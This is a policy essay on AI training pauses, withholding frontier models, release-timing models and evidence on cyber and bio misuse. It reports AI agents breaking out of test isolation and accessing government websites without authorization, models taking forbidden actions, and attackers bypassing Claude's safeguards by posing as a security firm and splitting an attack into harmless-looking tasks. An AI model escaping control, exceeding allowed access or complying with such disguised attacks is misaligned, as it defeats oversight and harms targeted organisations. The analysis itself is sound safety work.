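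There may be many more such cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face breach. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Google and Meta have also reported models taking unplanned or forbidden actions during tests, and the break-ins so far have had no significant consequences. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models can escape control before release, but much weaker evidence for MIRI's prediction about what a superintelligence would do.

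### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies stopped some training in 2026, for periods of weeks.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What it wanted the time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; announced on 18 August | Strengthening research systems and extending monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
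| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Investigating the September incident and adding two independent barriers |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protecting the weights from theft and improving alignment |

Pausing training would not have been enough in July, because the agents were already trained and were taking a test. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume, and on 18 August a significant number of tasks were still paused. Anyone who proposes halting training for safety reasons therefore has to say what should happen to existing models.

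According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Beaumont links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had accessed government websites without authorization, while 日本時事新聞 links it to the incident on 20 September. Training resumed after eleven days. OpenAI had described its fixes but had not set a public test for when they would be good enough, so the restart shows only that its leaders were satisfied.

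In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of November it had delayed pretraining. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it.

A company concerned about theft has good reason to stop training as well as release, because a model that hasn't been trained can't be stolen. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, planned to move more of its research into similar environments, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company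 also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one while it continued testing.

Six weeks is a short time in which to solve alignment, but Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that kept going, the delay would use up about half of its lead. Giving up that much is evidence that Anthropic takes the risk seriously. The delay is still far from what MIRI or the October 2025 signatories want, because Anthropic plans to restart when it is satisfied with its own security and safety work, not when scientists broadly agree that it is safe to continue.

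### OpenAI's three-stage review

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI partly accepted that danger begins before release. The document divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
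| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside that isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the event |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. A model in training may not have finished its safety training. Researchers also use models in larger setups than customers normally do, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training involves so many actions that people can't check each one. OpenAI now cuts its frontier training off from the internet and has its strongest models try to break through the barriers.

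Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it gets around safety restrictions and whether people can monitor it. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave. During internal deployment, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, and OpenAI calls the move to this stage a major change in risk. Before a wider release, it adds more tests, including tests by outside organizations for its most capable models.

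If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. But the reviews happen between stages, so none comes before training starts. A separate safety case has to cover the training run. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The new process puts the checkpoints in better places, but they aren't independent, because OpenAI still decides whether its own model passes.

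### Keeping the strongest models inside

A company that fears releasing a model but doesn't want to stop training could let only its own staff use it. Criminals would then have to steal the model or recruit an insider, and the company would have far fewer users to monitor. This would reduce misuse by outsiders, the first of the harms that OpenAI named in 2023.

Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In the same reply, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026), Anthropic said its responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". The summer's breaches support this. The reply would also suit a company looking for reasons to release its models, but Anthropic added that it might hold models back even when that was costly.

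Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described a model it had no plans to release but that its staff used heavily for coding, work by agents and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was a smaller step forward than Mythos had been. Still, a model that writes code and generates data at an AI company is probably helping to build later models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of the company's own AI tools, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. Withholding a model from release while using it internally does not slow work on its successor, and may speed it up if the company gives the model chips that would otherwise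 have served customers.

Private models could also concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a few people with exclusive access to very capable AI could seize control of a country, because they would need fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate. A company might also use a private model to find software flaws, design drugs or trade shares before anyone else could. According to Infocom, OpenAI argues that commercial competition limits concentrations of power. That protection weakens if the most capable models are never for sale.

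Companies could also build the model into narrower products for businesses, scientists or mathematicians, without giving customers its full abilities. Business Today describes this as one approach under consideration. It would spread some of the benefits and might make misuse harder, but the company would still have the full model, so the risks of escape and theft would be the same. Of these options, only not training the model removes both those risks and the company's private advantage, but it also gives up whatever good the model would have done.

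### Objections to a training halt

Some safety research needs advanced models. Researchers can't study how a model hides its reasoning until they have a model that does so. Part of what worried the employees in November seems to have appeared only in the strongest internal systems. OpenAI's summer pause also interrupted safety work. The company said its new requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it moved safety and alignment projects to the new environments first.

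This objection applies more strongly to switching off existing models than to stopping the training of new ones. A company that stops training can keep studying the models it has, and Amodei thinks current models could teach researchers a great deal. Anthropic is using its delay to move people into safety work, so the delay may well increase safety research in the short run. The objection would become stronger if a halt lasted years and researchers had already learned most of what they could from the older models.

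A halt might also lead to a sudden jump in the size of training runs once it ends. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold each year. If companies stop training for a year but keep installing chips, their first run afterwards can be four times as large as the last one before the halt. Researchers call this build-up of unused computing power an overhang. Safety researchers would gain a year but then face a bigger jump than they were used to. Limits on chips would prevent much of the build-up, which is one advantage of MIRI's proposal over a pause that covers training alone.

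Better methods can build up in the same way. Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing during its delay, so the model it starts training in January may use ideas that weren't ready in November. The delay might then set back the model's abilities by less than six weeks. Companies probably wouldn't recover all the lost time, though, because some problems appear only in large training runs, and developers can't solve those by planning.

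The hardest problem is checking that a company has stopped training. Anyone can see whether a model is on the market, but training happens inside data centres that may also be serving customers. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers because the model spends much of its training producing answers to be scored, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as training. A rule against new pretraining runs would still allow a company to make an existing model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

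OpenAI's new outside assessors couldn't verify a halt with the access they have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That could reveal a lot about the run, but to confirm a halt, METR would have to rule out any other runs by finding out what all the company's chips are doing.

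## How to work out when harm outweighs benefit

A developer usually has to choose between releasing a model now and waiting a bit longer, but OpenAI's 2023 statement weighs benefits against harms as if the choice were between releasing the model and never releasing it. Deciding whether to wait is easier because the public still gets most of the benefits later, so the developer only has to compare the harm the delay prevents with what is lost by waiting.

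### A rule for waiting one more period

Suppose a developer reconsiders its decision every three months. Waiting is better when

H > B + L + R

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| H: harm prevented | Expected harm if the model comes out now, minus expected harm if it comes out in three months | $1.5 billion |
| B: benefits forgone | What users would gain from the model in those three months, beyond what existing models give them | $0.6 billion |
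| L: learning forgone | The value of what people would learn from three months of use and couldn't learn another way | $0.2 billion |
| R: harm through rivals | Extra harm that less careful rivals do because this developer waited | $0.3 billion |

In this example, which uses invented values, an AI model is good at finding software flaws. If the developer releases it now, there is a 4% chance that criminals will use it in an attack that costs $50 billion. If the developer waits three months, software companies could fix many of the flaws and the developer could improve its safeguards, which would cut the chance to 1%. That drop of three percentage points reduces the expected harm by $1.5 billion. Waiting costs $1.1 billion, so the developer should wait.

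After three months, the developer repeats the calculation. If another wait would cut the chance of an attack only from 1% to 0.8%, it would prevent $0.1 billion in harm, and the developer should release the model. If the chance stayed at 4% however long the developer waited, a delay would achieve little. The developer would then have to decide whether to release the model at all by comparing its total benefits with its total harms.

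The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Starting value | The developer should release now if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack if released now | 4% | Below 3.2% |
| Chance of an attack if released in three months | 1% | Above 1.8% |
| Cost of an attack | $50 billion | Below about $37 billion |
| Benefits forgone | $0.6 billion | Above $1 billion |
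| Learning forgone | $0.2 billion | Above $0.6 billion |
| Harm through rivals | $0.3 billion | Above $0.7 billion |

The value of the learning would have to triple to change the answer, but the chance of an attack only has to fall by a fifth. Nobody can reliably tell a 4% chance from a 3.2% chance. In a close case like this one, the rule can't settle the argument, but it does show people which number they are arguing about. (Later sections look at real evidence on misuse, lost jobs and races between developers.)

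Staged access may be better than both options. Suppose giving vetted defenders the model during the three months preserves half of the benefits and half of the learning, but prevents only 80% of the harm that a full wait would. Staged access then prevents $1.2 billion in harm and costs $0.7 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion, compared with $0.4 billion for a full wait.

The rule can go wrong if the period is too short. If hospitals need nine months to update their software, a three-month wait may prevent almost no harm while a nine-month wait prevents a lot, so a developer should compare delays of several lengths. The result also depends on who does the calculation. A company loses revenue by waiting but pays for little of the damage when criminals attack somebody else. If it counted only a tenth of the harm in this example, it would release the model immediately.

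### Marginal risk and total risk

H should include only marginal risk, the harm that the release itself adds. For open-weight models, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) measures marginal risk relative to closed models and older technology, such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for the analysis. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk, examines existing defences, gathers evidence of added risk, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

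Kapoor and colleagues found that the evidence for marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse, and thought the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low. They expected these assessments to change as models and defences changed, so their findings about the models of early 2024 are a poor guide to the risk from a model like Astra.

Small marginal risks can still add up, and no developer will notice this by analysing only its own release. Suppose the yearly chance of a major cyberattack is 1%, and every developer follows the same rule: release a model if it adds no more than one percentage point to the current risk. Six releases, each from a different company, might go like this (the numbers are again invented):

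| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |

If each release is judged only by the risk it adds, several releases can pass easily and together raise the risk from 1% to 4%, even though a single release that raised it that much would have failed. The problem is worse when two companies plan to release similar models in the same week, because each can treat the other's model as already available and conclude that its own adds no risk.

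Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021 that OpenAI uses to assess biological weapons risk, would reveal the problem at the third release. But if the third company holds back, it prevents only half a point of risk, or none if a fourth company releases something equivalent. So marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer's halt would achieve, but judging whether developers as a group have gone too far requires looking at total risk. Enforcing a limit on that total requires someone with authority over all of them or an agreement between them.

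The total never goes above 1.5% if defenders cut the yearly chance by half a percentage point between releases. This is the argument for adaptation, and it depends on defenders keeping pace with the releases.

### Waiting for information

Developers often wait because they don't know how dangerous a model is and hope to find out. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Quasi-option value applies only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is hard to undo, and there is a chance to learn more.

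*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains the idea with a simple two-period calculation that also works for an open-weight release. Suppose releasing the model now brings a benefit of 2 in the first period. In the second period, there is a 70% chance that it proves mostly harmless and brings a benefit of 10, and a 30% chance that it proves harmful and brings a loss of 10. Releasing it now is worth 2 + 7 − 3 = 6, while waiting, learning nothing and releasing it anyway is worth 7 − 3 = 4.

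A developer that compared only these two options would release the model. But if it can find out during the first period whether the model is harmful, it can release the model only if it is harmless, and waiting is worth 70% of 10, or 7. The quasi-option value is 3, the difference between the value of waiting with the information and waiting without it. As Arrow and Fisher pointed out about developing land, acting now can still be better than waiting, even when the action is irreversible. If the first-period benefit were 4 instead of 2, releasing now would be worth 8, more than the 7 from waiting, and the developer should go ahead.

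In this example, the developer gets the information whether or not it releases anything. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest. With dependent learning, only the action produces the information, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. This strengthens the case for some development, though how much depends on how many wells the company needs.

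Suppose the developer can learn whether its model is harmful only by letting people use it, and a tenth of the intended users would be enough. It hosts the model for them but can't undo any harm that follows. This limited release is worth 0.2 + 7 − 0.3 = 6.9, which is better than a full release (6) or waiting without learning anything (4), and slightly worse than waiting for information that arrives anyway (7). If the developer needed half the intended users, the value would fall to 6.5.

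Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is often the more relevant kind for environmental decisions. AI developers learn in both ways. OpenAI learned about Astra's hacking ability from its own tests, but Anthropic learned about the Iran-linked group only from real use of Claude. A developer can also learn from a rival's release while it waits, but if every developer waited, there would be no new releases to learn from.

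### Three models of timing

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but might turn out to be harmful. In their model, some sectors can't switch back if a disaster comes, the damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Under these assumptions, a sector should adopt the new technology only when the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster at that time multiplied by the chance of being stuck with the technology and by the long-run cost.

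In their example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and there is a 20% chance that the new one will ever cause a disaster. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula implies that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and about 9 in the faster one, so with faster growth, adoption should start earlier but finish later. It should finish later because the last sectors to switch have the most to lose, and a more capable technology would do them more damage. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

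Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxes, or a ban on using it in the most exposed sectors until the danger looks small. In a different model by the economist Joshua Gans, making companies pay after harm occurs often works better than restricting them beforehand. That seems reasonable for ordinary losses, but a company can't compensate anyone for a disaster that bankrupts it or kills everybody.

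Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers that extreme case. AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, but every year of using it carries a fixed chance of extinction. Society should keep using AI as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, multiplying it by six gives 6%, which is below the 10% threshold, so society should continue. As people get richer, they value a year of life more, and at this level of risk society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the result is 12%, and society should stop immediately.

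If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, how long society should keep using it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years, get 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If people are somewhat more risk-averse (2 rather than 1 on a standard measure), society should stop after 4.5 years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says the yearly risks are "completely made up", so these results are useful mainly for showing how easily the answer changes.

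Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures harm and benefit in years of life instead of money. The paper considers only people alive today and assumes they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

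Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. People keep dying during the wait, at about 2.5% a year, so they should wait only while the risk is falling fast enough to make up for this. The best delay also depends on whether people value distant years less than near ones. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these cases:

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | All years count equally | Each year counts 3% less than the one before | The same 3%, but life afterwards is twice as good |
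|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, and most of the results in the table support this. But when the risk is high and safety research is slow, a different attitude to the future can change the best delay from zero to 29 years. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, and using test results to decide when to end the pause. The Hugging Face breach is a problem for this advice because it happened during testing.

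### Why the models disagree

In Jones's model, faster growth makes AI more worth the risk, because the yearly chance of extinction stays the same however capable the technology becomes. But if AI raised growth to only 5% a year, the model implies that society should not use it at all, even at a 1% risk. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that damage grows with capability, so when potential damage is large, faster growth eventually becomes a reason for caution. Their assumption seems closer to what has happened with hacking, where the same skill makes an AI model more useful to defenders and more dangerous in criminals' hands.

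Acemoglu and Lensman recommend waiting for decades, while Bostrom usually recommends a few years at most, largely because they disagree about how much harm delay does. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a year's delay means losing a little growth, while in Bostrom's it means the deaths of people who might otherwise have lived for centuries. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that if early use helped people learn, it could make sense to experiment in a few sectors. Jones leaves learning out, so a pause in his model never makes AI safer. In a 2024 post on *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden adds safety progress to Jones's model and, after a correction in 2025, finds that some pauses are worthwhile.

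Jones is much less cautious when he assumes that AI also extends lives, and like Bostrom he then finds that large risks can be worth taking. Extra money matters less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life can be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether AI will lead to medicine that extends lives.

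The most important assumption in Bostrom's paper is that only people alive today count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers humanity's survival instead. Its rule is to wait until another year of safety work would improve the odds of a safe launch by less than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. In Bostrom's example of a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, if the risk from other causes is 0.1% a year (an invented figure), the best delay is about 29 years rather than Bostrom's 8 months. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work and says his paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In what appears to be his comment under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he adds that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered.

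None of the three models includes a rival developer that keeps going, so they provide no estimate for the R term. Bostrom discusses rivals but doesn't model them. He thinks a pause is relatively attractive when the leading company uses up its own lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer but might push the work into secret military projects or become permanent.

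Bostrom's argument also applies much more to training than to release. In his model, lives are lost because superintelligence arrives later. A company that holds back a finished hacking model for three months while it keeps training the next one may not delay superintelligence at all.

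## Does holding a model back keep it from malicious actors?

Holding a model back prevents little misuse if the model would barely have helped attackers, if its safeguards would have blocked that help, or if attackers can soon get something just as good elsewhere. The evidence on these points differs a lot between biology and hacking.

### How much models help attackers

The most careful study of uplift so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.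 Nobody taught the participants or gave them protocols, and the graders didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

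This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into virologists, and weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. On the other hand, a trained biologist could spot a model's mistakes and might gain more from it than a novice. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers probably don't explain the weak result.

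Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, so a developer deciding on a release today can't assume the result still holds.

For hacking, the best evidence comes from tests of what models can do by themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

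In May, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had failed to complete it at all. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from the difference between three successes and six, so the second range is better evidence that the model had improved.

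These networks had no one defending them. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test also has no comparison group of human attackers, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. Still, someone who could never do 20 hours of expert work might now be able to pay for a model to do it. AISI estimates that a full-length run on this range with Opus 4.6 costs about $85.

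Hacking also involves two skills that a halt might affect differently. An attacker has to find a flaw, then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them about exploits. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

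Epoch AI found much less evidence of a leap in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and some small open models could recognize several of those Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. Withholding the model would therefore have kept back mainly its ability to turn known flaws into attacks.

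Attackers have used released models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

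This case can't show how much Claude helped, because state hackers might have broken into the same organizations without it. A case Anthropic described in August 2025 is more suggestive. One criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them, which would normally have needed a team.

Reports like these probably miss most misuse. A company can report only what it notices on its own servers, and nobody monitors a model that attackers have downloaded. Companies also choose what to publish.

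### Whether safeguards remove the help

If safeguards worked perfectly, a developer could release a dangerous model without helping any criminals. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) said its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. But finding them was getting harder. The testers needed about 10 minutes to find a general method for getting forbidden biological help out of one model, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

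A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert effort to bypass will stop many casual criminals, but not an intelligence service. It may also stop fewer people than it seems to, because one expert can share the method, and the developer then has to notice and close the gap. Similarly, OpenAI's jailbreak results for Astra improved a lot, but some requests still got through.

The group in Anthropic's November report got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Training a model to refuse such requests is unlikely to prevent this, because real security companies ask for the same things. Anthropic caught the group by monitoring its accounts, which it then banned. Monitoring limited the damage, but some organizations had already lost data.

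Open-weight models have much weaker protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but a few retries were enough to get past the refusal. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an outside evaluation of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which found the model only a few months behind the leaders in ability but far behind in safety.

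An attacker can choose the least protected model that is good enough for the job. Better safeguards on one company's model therefore help only if attackers can't get similar abilities from another model. In discussing Mythos Preview, Just Security argues that safeguards have to cover every model with dangerous abilities, including Chinese open-weight ones. A halt has the same weakness, so its effect depends on how soon an unprotected equivalent appears.

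### How long attackers have to wait

The main concern is open-weight models, which attackers can run without safeguards. Since January 2026, these models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to an analysis Epoch AI published in May. The analysis uses an index that combines many benchmarks of general ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October.

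The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It also judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

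Tests of general ability are also a poor substitute for tests of hacking. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models on 70 short, single-skill hacking tasks and on a cyber range called The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the range it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, but a real attack is more like the range.

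| Models compared | Lag behind the best closed models | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models from January to September 2025, hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
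| GLM-5.3, index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

GLM-5.3, the last model in the table, shows how quickly hacking ability can improve. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2, and built both on the same base model. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the new model, reports that further training more than doubled its scores on exploit benchmarks and that its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected.

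Z.ai then delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks for safety work and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen quote one observer who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. Two weeks is very little time to fix software, but the delay suggests that American companies can't assume their Chinese rivals will release everything immediately.

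On Epoch AI's hacking index, the subject of an October analysis listed in its *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August puts that level in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 did beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a narrower benchmark of known software flaws, with a score of 84.5%. But Epoch AI thinks the best models have almost exhausted what CyberGym can measure, so that result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up.

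A halt might also lengthen these lags. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim. If it is true, some open-weight developers rely on access to the models they copy, so withholding a model would slow them down as well as keep it from criminals. Measured lags would then understate how much a halt delays these developers, because nearly all of the measurements come from periods when the leading models were on sale.

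### What Mythos Preview's head start achieved

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

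Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including some less careful ones, to have similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, raised the possibility that similar risks already existed outside the company.

Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated another $4 million to open-source security groups. Most of the organizations it named are large. Hospitals and schools would benefit mainly through updates to the software they use, if they install those updates.

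Anthropic reported the first results on 22 May in an update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

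Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The counts of flaws the model rated high or critical fall steeply at each step.

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed that they were real | 1,587 |
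| People had confirmed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking them first, because maintainers asked it to.)

Anthropic estimated that almost 3,900 of the 6,202 would turn out to be real and serious. Maintainers had fixed about 2% of that estimated total after six and a half weeks. Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to check each one, write a fix and test it. A serious bug took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list for security professionals, quotes Anthropic's totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed by the same date, counting every severity.

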